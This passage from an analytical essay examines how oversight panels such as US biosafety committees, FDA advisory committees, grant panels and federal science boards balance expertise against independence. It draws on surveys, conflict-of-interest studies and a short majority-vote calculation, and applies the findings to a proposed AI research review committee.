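- A biological safety officer if the institution works at level 3 or 4, grows cultures of more than 10 litres or studies gene drives.
- Adequate expertise for research on gene drives or human participants, from consultants if necessary.

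Members may not help to review or approve a project if they work on it, expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it, except to supply information the committee asks for. NIH also recommends, but does not require, a member who represents the laboratory technicians. NIH (2024) set 30 September 2024 as the starting date for the newest terms, which cover gene drives.

The rule is fairly strict about members' knowledge but less strict about their independence. It stops members from voting on their own experiments, but not on those of a close colleague or their head of department. NIH suggests local health officials and people active in environmental causes for the outside seats, but institutions can choose others. The rule does not mention former employees, so a university could arguably give an outside seat to one of its retired professors.

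### What the outsiders contributed

In *Institutional biosafety committees and public participation*, Dutton and Hochheimer (1982) assessed the public's role as an "experiment". In 1987, GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees. It received 261 replies, 205 from universities and other public-sector institutions and 56 from companies.

| Chairs' answers | Public sector | Companies |
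|---|---|---|
| Outsiders suggest worthwhile improvements to review procedures | 67% | 81% |
| Outsiders promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| Outsiders sometimes raise scientific issues that insiders would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| Outsiders have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |
| No full meeting on recombinant DNA in two years | 25% | 9% |
| Committee required more containment than NIH did for some research | 19% | 36% |
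| Committee rarely or never denied approval | 93% | 98% |

The companies look better on most of these measures, but only about half of those doing such research had registered a committee, and those that volunteered were probably more careful than the rest. The chairs were also judging their own committees, which may have made the results look better than they should. About three-quarters of the chairs would have kept the outside seats even if NIH had stopped requiring them, so some evidently wanted to keep people who they thought contributed very little.

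The choice of outsiders may explain part of the disappointment. Their most common background was genetic engineering, which the chairs considered the least important for an outsider. The chairs most wanted people from public health, but only about a quarter of the committees had an outsider from that field. About 45 percent of chairs thought it important to have an ecologist, but only one committee had one.

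An outside genetic engineer is useful on a committee because he or she can follow a protocol and has no stake in the institution's grants. But he or she probably shares the insiders' view of which hazards matter, and may have experiments awaiting approval from a similar committee elsewhere. Somebody with different knowledge could usefully have filled the second outside seat. Even so, 93 percent of the public-sector committees formally met the requirement for two outside members.

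### Committees that did not meet or did not know

Even a committee with the right members may seldom meet. A quarter of the public-sector committees in GAO's survey had not met to discuss recombinant DNA in two years, and another 14 percent had met once. Some had little to discuss, since 13 percent had received no proposals in the past year. Others decided by post or telephone, or left the decision to the chair. For research that needed approval, 12 percent of public-sector chairs said the full committee never decided at a meeting, and 7 percent said the chair always decided alone.

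The low rate of refusals is harder to interpret. Four out of five public-sector committees approved most proposals without changes, perhaps because members did not examine their colleagues' work closely. Some plans may also have improved before the vote, since 84 percent of chairs in that group said a member had consulted with researchers to help them comply.

Committees also missed some experiments. About a third of public-sector chairs thought it at least somewhat likely that research requiring their approval was under way without their knowledge. GAO compared the chairs' answers with an earlier survey of researchers and found 25 universities where someone was considering releasing genetically engineered organisms outdoors. The committee chairs at 16 of them expected no such proposal in the next two years.

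The chair of the biosafety committee at Montana State University also did not know about an experiment there when it began. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant scientist at the university, put altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to test whether the bacteria would fight Dutch elm disease, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him that he needed its approval first. The university had set up the committee only six months earlier, and Strobel had not answered the chair's letter asking departments about such projects. He wrote to the committee nearly a month after starting the experiment.

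Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, first called the experiment "civil disobedience". He later admitted that he had been wrong, and he destroyed the trees. The university's president reprimanded him, and the EPA said his future applications would need a co-sponsor and prior review by the committee. The committee's chair wanted tougher penalties, though he accepted that the risk was low. Strobel's standing may have protected him, but an EPA official said the agency could do nothing more, and the committee concluded that the NIH guidelines probably did not apply because it did not think the bacteria contained recombinant DNA. Choosing better members would not have given the committee power over a researcher who ignored it.

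### The Sunshine Project's requests for minutes

The guidelines entitle the public to see a committee's minutes. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 committees to ask for theirs. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities declined and some seemed to have no active committee. Hammond recalled that the committee at Utah State, where scientists studied potential biological weapons, "had not met in like 10 years, or maybe ever".

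According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), Hammond used the responses to evaluate 218 college and university committees. He concluded that they were not ready to also review research that terrorists or armies might misuse. NIH investigated his complaints but thought that many universities had simply misunderstood its broadly written guidelines. It sent the committees two memos in 2004. A memo from that year, Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), covers how to prepare minutes and give the public access to them.

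The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees, which found that fewer than 5 percent provided "adequate" public oversight. The project, which campaigned against weapons proliferation, judged committees by how they responded to its own requests for information. A university might review experiments well and still respond poorly to such requests, so the figure is better evidence of secrecy than of unsafe research, though a committee with no minutes to send has a more basic problem than secrecy. For its next survey, the Sunshine Project (2006) gave institutions about six weeks to reply and threatened to report to NIH those that did not.

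Hammond and Margaret Race published an evaluation of the committees in 2008. CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, announced a talk for that February titled "Institutional Biosafety Committees: A System in Need of Overhaul". The speaker found serious, continuing problems in four or five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions.

Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of those that replied were breaking NIH's rules by failing to train their members or by approving research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. These surveys are more persuasive than Hammond's because the committees were reporting their own failings, and those that never replied may well have been worse.

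Some of the variation is reasonable. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a later national survey, attributes the vast differences among committees to the varying sizes and needs of their institutions. A small college with two cloning projects needs to know about both, but its committee does not need to meet monthly.

### Committees that raised objections

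Around 2007, NIH found that Virginia Tech's biosafety committee was not working properly and made its members go back over all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, a young insect geneticist who had just joined, later became chair. He told Undark that researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Under the new system, he assigned each protocol, 50 to 100 pages long, to members who knew the subject. If nobody on campus did, he sent it to a specialist at another institution.

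Adelman was seeking tenure at the time, which required the approval of senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans were not good enough. A professor near retirement would have risked much less. He concluded that such committees can work if they have a dedicated chair and strong support from the university. NIH's intervention mattered too, because his expertise would have achieved little on a committee that was still approving everything without scrutiny.

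Undark's reporter asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks, but four eventually sent both minutes and an invitation. The three meetings Undark observed were brisk and substantive. At New York Medical College, members debated whether work with a virus used in gene therapy belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. At Columbia, a laboratory wanted to study the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and a community member questioned whether its procedures would keep the two from mixing.

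That community member had experience in clinical research, which helps explain the quality of the question. Columbia's outsider was knowledgeable and unaffiliated, a combination the rule permits but does not require. Members who knew a reporter was present may have been unusually diligent, and institutions with bad committees were presumably less likely to invite a reporter.

GAO's survey also contains signs of real scrutiny. Thirteen committees had reviewed proposals to release engineered organisms outdoors, and two had rejected at least one. The committees that required more containment than NIH also changed what researchers could do. None of this proves that a committee prevented an accident, which would be very hard to show.

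Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a member of its biosafety committee for 20 years, thinks the committee works well. But he objects to letting institutions judge their own research, and he wants an independent federal agency to enforce binding rules. NIH told Undark that it did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder. In Boston, a separate committee convened by the city's health commission must approve all research at biosafety levels 3 and 4. An official at Boston University said that the local rules do not necessarily make anyone safer, while the commission said that its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight cannot.

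### Committees for hire

GAO found 312 registered committees in 1987. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports 1,362 by September 2019. Much of the later growth came from clinics and biotechnology companies testing gene therapies and similar products. Many of them hire a firm to supply the committee. Undark reported that by 2022 three firms together ran more than 1,000 committees.

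One of the three, Advarra, has a core group of experts who serve on hundreds of committees, and keeps a list of people in every major US city who can fill the community seats at short notice. It aims to review a proposal within six business days. Another firm, Clinical Biosafety Services, charged about $6,000 a year and paid the members it recruited about $150 a meeting.

Biosafety committees run by commercial firms may well have more expertise in gene therapy than a small clinic could assemble alone. Their experts don't work alongside the applicants, so they have less reason to be lenient. But a client can switch firms if its firm rejects proposals too often. Advarra, one of these firms, responded to this concern by saying that members' pay does not depend on their decisions and that rubber-stamping would damage its reputation. The seats for community members are harder to defend. David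 Gillum, the chief safety officer at Arizona State University, said companies had asked him to fill one, although he was a prominent biosafety expert. He still thought the firms met NIH's requirements.

### One outsider or two

Ethics boards, which US regulations call institutional review boards, approve research on human subjects. They also need at least five members, but only one must be unaffiliated, according to Jordan's summary of the federal rule. If that person misses a meeting, nobody from outside is present. A lone outsider who objects may have to oppose everyone else in the room, and has no other outsider to ask whether a doubt is reasonable or naive.

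A second outside member should help, though probably not much if both are geneticists from a nearby university. GAO's survey cannot show how large the effect is, because nearly all the biosafety committees had two outside members.

### Published minutes and the 2026 draft policy

NIH eventually adopted much of what Hammond had wanted. On 1 June 2025, under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH began publishing the name and role of every member of every active committee. It also expects institutions to post the approved minutes of all meetings held from that date, with permitted redactions. Previously, people had to request them. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) advises institutions to write minutes that show the public that the committee is doing its job. Anyone can now check whether a committee meets and who its outside members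 are, but can still learn about disagreements among members only if the minutes record them.

A broader revision began that September, when NIH (2025) announced a plan to modernize its biosafety rules. The resulting draft, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace the guidelines first issued in 1976. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and the existing guidelines remain in force until it issues a final version. The table draws partly on NIH's (2026) summary of the main changes.

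| | Current rules | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids | Genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, natural human pathogens, toxins and prions |
| Minimum membership | Five, including two unaffiliated | The same, and the two must have votes |
| Conflicts of interest | Own project or direct financial interest | Any other conflict as well |
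| Laboratory technicians | Recommended seat | No seat mentioned |
| Approval by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed lower-risk work |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted online by the institution |

The draft would also replace simple registration with a written assurance that requires NIH approval, granted for up to four years at a time. Each institution would have to disclose whether an outside firm runs its committee. These changes would make it easier to spot a committee that exists only on paper.

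Approval by a single member is more debatable. It would let the full committee spend its time on the dangerous experiments, and the committee would still be told of each approval. But the list of lower-risk work includes some natural microbes that cause human disease, and the member who approves it need not be an outsider. The draft would allow some of the shortcuts that the earlier surveys counted as violations. It would also drop the recommended technicians' seat, which Cambridge's residents had thought important enough to require, although GAO found in 1987 that few committees had followed the recommendation.

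### Jordan's committee for AI research

Sara Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, proposed in 2019 that institutions doing AI research should have their own version of biosafety committees. She thought these committees were the best model because they also judge research with uncertain risks. The AI committees would sort projects into four risk groups, as biologists do with microbes. Game software would go in the lowest group, and a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control would go in the highest. Riskier projects would also need review by a federal committee.

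Each local committee would have at least seven human members representing expertise in AI design and programming, including at least one unaffiliated community member. Jordan compared the experts to the veterinarians on animal research committees and wanted them to have "substantive, not merely procedural, power". Another member would speak "for" AI as its capabilities grew, much as animal advocates speak for animals. An AI system might eventually take part.

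The emphasis on technical knowledge is sensible, but Jordan took her minimum number of outsiders from the ethics boards. One in seven is a smaller share than the two in five required on the smallest biosafety committee, and the community would be guaranteed no more seats than the AI systems. The wording also leaves unclear whether the community member should be another programmer, and GAO's survey suggests that many institutions would choose one.

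Jordan warned that earlier review systems suffered from stacked memberships and capture by powerful interests. She also noted that expertise was sometimes concentrated in the body that governed the boards instead of on the boards themselves. She intended her federal committee as a further check, but she modelled it on NExTRAC, which did not review individual trials. In her list of requirements, she did not specify who would appoint the local committees. If they followed the biosafety model, the company or university doing the research would choose all their members.

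## What studies of panels have measured, 2006–2026

The histories of the RAC, the Cambridge board and the local biosafety committees give examples of how a member's stake in the outcome or the lack of a specialist can affect a decision, but they can't show how often this happens. Measuring that requires many similar decisions, which researchers have found on drug committees, grant panels, journals and bank boards. None of these bodies oversees AI, and several judge merit or profit more than danger, so the results apply only loosely to AI oversight.

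### Financial ties on US drug committees

The FDA asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve particular drugs. Members declare any financial ties to the drug's maker and its competitors. Meeting transcripts record the declarations and the votes, so researchers can compare how members with ties voted with how colleagues without ties voted at the same meeting.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) drew on transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73 percent of the meetings, but committee members withdrew over such a tie only about 1 percent of the time. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee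 Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) repeated the analysis under a contract with the FDA. It started from Lurie's data and added meetings up to early 2008, including some on medical devices and vaccines.

Both teams calculated a relative risk, which is the likelihood that a member with a tie voted for the product divided by the likelihood that a member without one did. A figure of 1 means ties made no difference. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

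| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39), 11 meetings | 0.85 (0.66–1.10), 39 meetings |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28), 18 meetings | 1.13 (0.98–1.29), 57 meetings |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17), 23 meetings | 1.07 (0.95–1.21), 71 meetings |

The two teams worked for opposite sides of the argument, but their estimates are fairly close. Every range in the larger sample includes 1, so chance could explain the differences found there. The exception came from a second test, in which Ackerley and colleagues simulated how members with ties to a competitor would have voted if they had behaved like members without ties at the same meeting. They expected 82.5 votes for the product and counted 95.

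That result is odd, because a member with money in a rival company would seem to have a reason to vote against the drug. The FDA took it as evidence that financial interests were not biasing votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might go with a friendlier attitude to the industry. Neither study could test this explanation. If it is true, it would be a bigger problem for an oversight body than an occasional bought vote, because a whole panel could share the attitude and no disclosure form covers it.

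Members' conflicts of interest rarely changed the outcome of a vote. Lurie and colleagues excluded every voter with a conflict and found that no outcome changed. When Ackerley and colleagues did the same for 139 meetings, seven outcomes changed, but six of those changes only made or broke a deadlock. The other would have reversed a 9-to-6 committee vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, would exceed its risks in young children with no history of wheezing.

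Lurie's sample did not include a more troubling vote, at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie's method would have excluded the meeting whatever its date, because the FDA did not classify it as one about a specific product.

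Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60 percent chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear difference from those with no ties (the odds ratio was 1.16, which chance could easily explain).

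The largest effect was among people who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone. Their odds of voting in its favor were almost five times as high, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 83 percent. This result seems a better guide than the earlier studies, which grouped people tied only to the sponsor with people tied to several companies. But a company may well invite specialists to advise it because they already like its drug, and researchers can't tell from voting records whether a favorable vote reflects that earlier opinion, gratitude or self-interest.

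Excluding specialists with conflicts of interest can also leave a panel without expertise it needs. One committee considered the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Lurie and colleagues thought such gaps were avoidable, since 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept declared conflicts to 20 percent of appearances or fewer. The muraglitazar committee could presumably have brought in another cardiologist, but in a much smaller field, such as a technique that only a few laboratories use, there may be no other specialist available.

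### Lay members with industry ties

FDA drug committees also include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) traced the affiliations of about 137 of these representatives, who attended 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that had taken money from a drug company that year. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

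These ties are less direct than a consulting fee, and some of the representatives were unpaid volunteers. The researchers did not test whether the ties affected votes, and they probably undercounted the ties because they relied on what groups disclosed online. Still, the figures are a useful warning that reserving a seat for someone from outside the field does not ensure that the person is free of the industry's money. GAO found a similar problem on biosafety committees, where universities often filled the outside seats with genetic engineers.

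### Specialists judging their own field

Apart from money, specialists can also be lenient because scientists tend to think their own subject is important. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure this preference and the value of specialist knowledge together, using the panels of working scientists that score NIH grant applications.

A reviewer who favours applications in his or her own field may be biased or may simply be recognizing good work. In a 2013 draft, Li separated these two explanations using data on almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Each panel had "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and temporary members, who had similar scientific qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been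 cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Any difference in their success should then come from having influential reviewers in the same field rather than from being better known.

Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. NIH expected so much preliminary work that applicants often published the research even without the grant. Li matched application titles to papers published too soon for the grant to have affected them, then counted those papers' later citations.

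Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Reviewers therefore favoured their own fields, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there. Treating related applicants as unrelated would have removed both effects and, in the draft's estimate, lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The published article concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

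This is the best evidence that a panel can lose more by excluding interested specialists than by keeping them, but the margin is small and depends on how much harm a mistake does. A grant panel that favours a mediocre project wastes some money, whereas a panel that passes a dangerous one may cause much greater harm. Citations would not reveal that harm, since dangerous research can be widely cited. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also warned that a field that looks like an "old boys club" may put off newcomers.

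Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers tended to give lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. They ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school, randomly assigning 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease in question. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. The researchers then compared each reviewer's field with the proposal's content, using 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal with usable scores.

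In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, the reviewers closest to a subject scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those furthest from it. The researchers think that specialists notice more flaws. They found little sign of self-interest, since the effect was no stronger for highly novel proposals close to a reviewer's field, which might have been the most threatening to a competitor. Reviewers of all kinds also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The study had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so it can't show that the harsher scores were more accurate.

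The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Li's reviewers knew the applicants' names and debated in person, and some had more influence than others. The reviewers in the experiment worked alone on anonymous proposals. It seems plausible that specialists find more faults when they judge a plan by itself, and are more generous when they know that a colleague or ally wrote it. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* (2019) cites supporting evidence from Sweden, where medical grant applicants succeeded about 15 percent more often when they had a personal affiliation with committee members. A university biosafety committee resembles Li's panels much more than it does the experiment, and it could hardly hide which laboratory had asked to work with a particular virus.

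Specialists may not be very accurate either. Boudreau and colleagues note that reviewers of the same proposal often disagree almost as much as chance would predict. According to the trade publication Lab Manager, a study by Casadevall and colleagues found that NIH scores barely predicted which of the top fifth of grants would produce the most cited work, although they did separate the top fifth from the bottom half. That level of accuracy might be enough for a panel that only has to catch very dangerous projects, if danger is as easy to recognize as bad science.

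### A Nobel laureate's name

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much a famous name affects reviewers in *Nobel and novice*. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate at the same university, wrote a finance paper together. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

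Some invitations named an author, which affected who agreed to take part. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent accepted when the invitation named Smith and 28.5 percent accepted when it named Inoua. The main comparison therefore uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
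| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

These differences are very large for an identical manuscript. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the content more highly, including how well the data supported the conclusions. The reviewers were anonymous, so they had nothing to gain by flattering Smith. More eminent reviewers, as measured by citations to their own work, were affected about as much as the rest.

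The reviewers' job was to check the paper, even though a reviewer with little time could reasonably suppose that Smith, a laureate, was less likely than a stranger to have made a basic error. An oversight panel that relaxes its checks for a famous applicant also neglects part of its job.

The experiment used one paper at one journal, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Weaker signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that carried the names of countries and universities of higher or lower prestige, and found little effect. But *The present and future of peer review* (2025) describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities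 and top companies. The results may differ because a scientist's fame is harder to ignore than a university's, or because rating a short abstract for a survey is quite different from judging a full paper.

These reviewers were all judging an author, but a laureate on an oversight panel is a colleague. No study here measures how often members defer to a famous colleague, but people who find a laureate's paper more convincing would probably also find a laureate's argument in a meeting more convincing. The physicists Collins studied had said this about one of their fellow physicists.

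### Financial experts on bank boards

Independent directors oversee a company on behalf of its owners and are supposed to have no other tie to it. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Those banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. In an October 2010 draft, they reported that the link between expertise and losses was stronger at larger banks. These findings contrast with the view, held by many people after the crisis, that banks had failed because their boards did not understand the risks.

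Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. They attribute this to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards.

Neither study assigned experts to banks at random. Banks that already planned to take risks might have wanted directors who understood complicated loans, in which case the experts did not cause the losses. The American directors may also have been doing their job as they saw it, because shareholders profit from successful risks and can lose no more than their investment when a bank fails. Expertise presumably helps a board pursue whatever aim it has, and a board that answers to investors may use it to take risks more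 skilfully.

In another version of the 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues found that banks with a larger share of independent directors had lower market-based measures of risk. The results on how such banks performed in the crisis were mixed, so the finding does not prove that independence protects a bank. Still, it suggests that independence and expertise can have opposing effects on a board.

### How much shared bias would cancel expertise?

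A simple calculation shows how badly a shared interest would have to distort a panel of specialists before a panel of less knowledgeable people did better. Suppose that nine members vote on whether to stop a hazardous project, and the majority decides. On one panel, every member is a generalist who recognizes the hazard 60 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least five of them are right is

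P = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. Nine specialists who are each right 80 percent of the time reach the correct majority with probability 0.98.

Now suppose that the specialists share an interest in seeing such projects go ahead, and that in a fraction b of hazardous cases it leads all nine to vote yes. They then stop a hazardous project with probability 0.98 × (1 − b). This equals the generalists' 0.73 when b is about 0.25. Past that point, the generalists catch more hazards. The same sum for specialists of different ability gives:

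| Each specialist is right | Majority is right, with no shared interest | Shared interest that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83% | 11% of hazardous cases |
| 70% | 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 98% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 27% |

The last row shows that even specialists who never made an honest mistake would do worse than the generalists if their shared interest decided more than 27 percent of hazardous cases. Past a certain level of competence, a panel gains very little by recruiting better experts and much more by recruiting some who don't share the interest.

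The calculation counts only hazardous projects. When a project is safe, a bias towards approval gives the right answer. If half of all projects were safe and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the specialists would do better than the generalists unless the shared interest decided more than about 51 percent of all cases. In dangerous research, however, a missed hazard would usually do more harm than a needless delay. The example also assumes that generalists have no shared interest, but eminent generalists may all want to keep their seats.

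Li's results support the assumption that specialists judge better within their field, but no study here supports the figures of 80 and 60 percent. If the true gap is small, as Li's 2 to 3 percent might suggest, a modest bias would cancel it.

The assumption that members make mistakes independently looks wrong. Nine independent members who were each right 80 percent of the time would vote unanimously in only about 13 percent of cases. In Lurie's sample, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, even though those panels often had more than nine voters. Some of the drugs must have been easy to judge, but members also hear the same presentations and listen to each other. Huber's experiment suggests that a famous name can also push many people towards the same mistake. Shared mistakes would make both panels less reliable than the table implies.

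The FDA studies come closest to measuring the shared interest, and they found that conflicted members almost never decided the outcome. However, only 28 percent of the members and consultants at the meetings Lurie studied had declared a tie, and the ties were to different companies. By contrast, at least half of the RAC's original members had a known or likely use for the technique they were regulating. The FDA figures are therefore weak evidence about a panel on which most people want the same research to continue, and Pham-Kanter's results for sponsors' own advisers are a more relevant warning.

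Mixing the two groups works less well than one might expect if members only vote. A panel of four such specialists (each right 80 percent of the time) and five generalists would catch 89 percent of hazards when no member had an interest in the project. If all four specialists voted yes out of interest, the five generalists would all have to vote no to stop the project, which would happen only 8 percent of the time. If the specialists voted this way in a quarter of hazardous cases, the mixed panel would catch 69 percent of hazards overall, slightly fewer than either of the other panels.

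Generalists on a mixed panel therefore need influence beyond their votes. They can question the specialists before the vote, as the Cambridge residents did, or the panel can let a minority hold up a project, as NIH's director in effect did with the first gene transfer experiment. If any three members could stop a project, the five generalists would catch 68 percent of hazards even if every specialist ignored them. But the same rule would block about 57 percent of safe projects when everyone voted honestly.

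## Science panels remade by those who appoint them, 2012–2026

Generalists must keep their seats on a panel to restrain specialists who have a stake in its advice. On most US federal science panels, whoever appoints the members can also dismiss them. Since 2014, administrations of both parties have replaced many or all members of panels on dangerous pathogens, pollution and vaccines, usually saying the change would improve the advice.

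The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires these panels to be fairly balanced, but it does not give anyone a right to sue. Challengers must sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of agencies. They must show that a final decision injured them and that the agency either acted unlawfully or failed to explain the decision. The Advisory Committee Act sets no grounds for dismissing members.

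| Panel | Who appoints | Seats | Usual term | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2004) | Health secretary | Up to 25 | Fixed, but often extended | Fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement |
| EPA Science Advisory Board (1978) | EPA administrator | At least 9 | 3 years | Ability to evaluate scientific and technical information |
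| EPA Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (1977) | EPA administrator | 7 | 3 years | Must include a doctor, a National Academy of Sciences member and someone from state air agencies |
| Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (1964) | Health secretary | 17 filled in June 2025 | 4 years | Immunization and public health, or the use, study or safety of vaccines |

### The biosecurity board and the H5N1 papers

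After the anthrax letters of 2001, the National Academies recommended a standing board to advise on biological research that terrorists might misuse. The government created one in 2004 and gave it an office at NIH. By early 2012 most of its members were microbiologists or public health specialists. The board also included Susan Ehrlich, a former appeals judge; Randall Murch, a former FBI scientist; and David Franz, who had commanded the army's infectious disease laboratory. This mixture was sensible because the board's questions involved both viruses and terrorism.

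In 2011 the government asked the board about two unpublished papers. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a virus related to H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. NIH had helped fund both projects. In December the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals held the papers back.

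The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. This time it supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper by 18 votes to none, and of Fouchier's by 12 to 6. In the meantime, Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, and officials had found no workable way to share the full details only with people who needed them.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted in the minority, wrote to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got, and that the board had relied on outside experts whose laboratories did similar work. NIH rejected the charge. The new data were real, so the members who changed their minds had a respectable reason. But NIH had funded the experiments and also ran the board's office, which is a poor arrangement even if everyone behaved well. The papers appeared in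 May and June, about six months after the board first objected.

In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the original members, who had been on the board since 2005, that their service was over. It presented the change as overdue rotation. Osterholm was among those who left, but length of service explains the list better than how anyone voted. The timing was still unfortunate. The board had not met for well over a year, and that summer government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and had found forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked the board for advice soon after it had lost many of the people who knew the argument best.

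No one sued, and a lawsuit would probably have failed. The new members were also qualified, so it would have been hard to argue that the board was unbalanced.

The new board was willing to recommend tighter oversight. In 2016 it recommended an extra review before the government funded the few projects likely to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The government adopted a similar system in 2017. In January 2023 the board voted unanimously to extend the review to less extreme pathogens, which many virologists thought went too far. Much of that advice went into a federal policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

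The day before, the president ordered a replacement. In *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump (2025) told the director of the White House science office to write guidance on dangerous research, in coordination with the budget director and the national security adviser and in consultation with the health secretary and other agency heads. The order did not include the biosecurity board among them. The government's main reason was the danger of laboratory accidents, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) described as the likely cause of COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. Scientists still dispute the cause of COVID-19, but one can think the old rules were too weak without settling that question, as the board itself did in 2023.

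A new policy followed in July 2026. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared its vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support. The board had spent much of its time since 2014 on such definitions.

It is unclear whether the board still functions. Public Citizen counted 49 NIH committees among the 75 that the health department closed in 2025. Whether or not the board was one of them, a president who didn't want its advice could give its work to someone else without dismissing any members.

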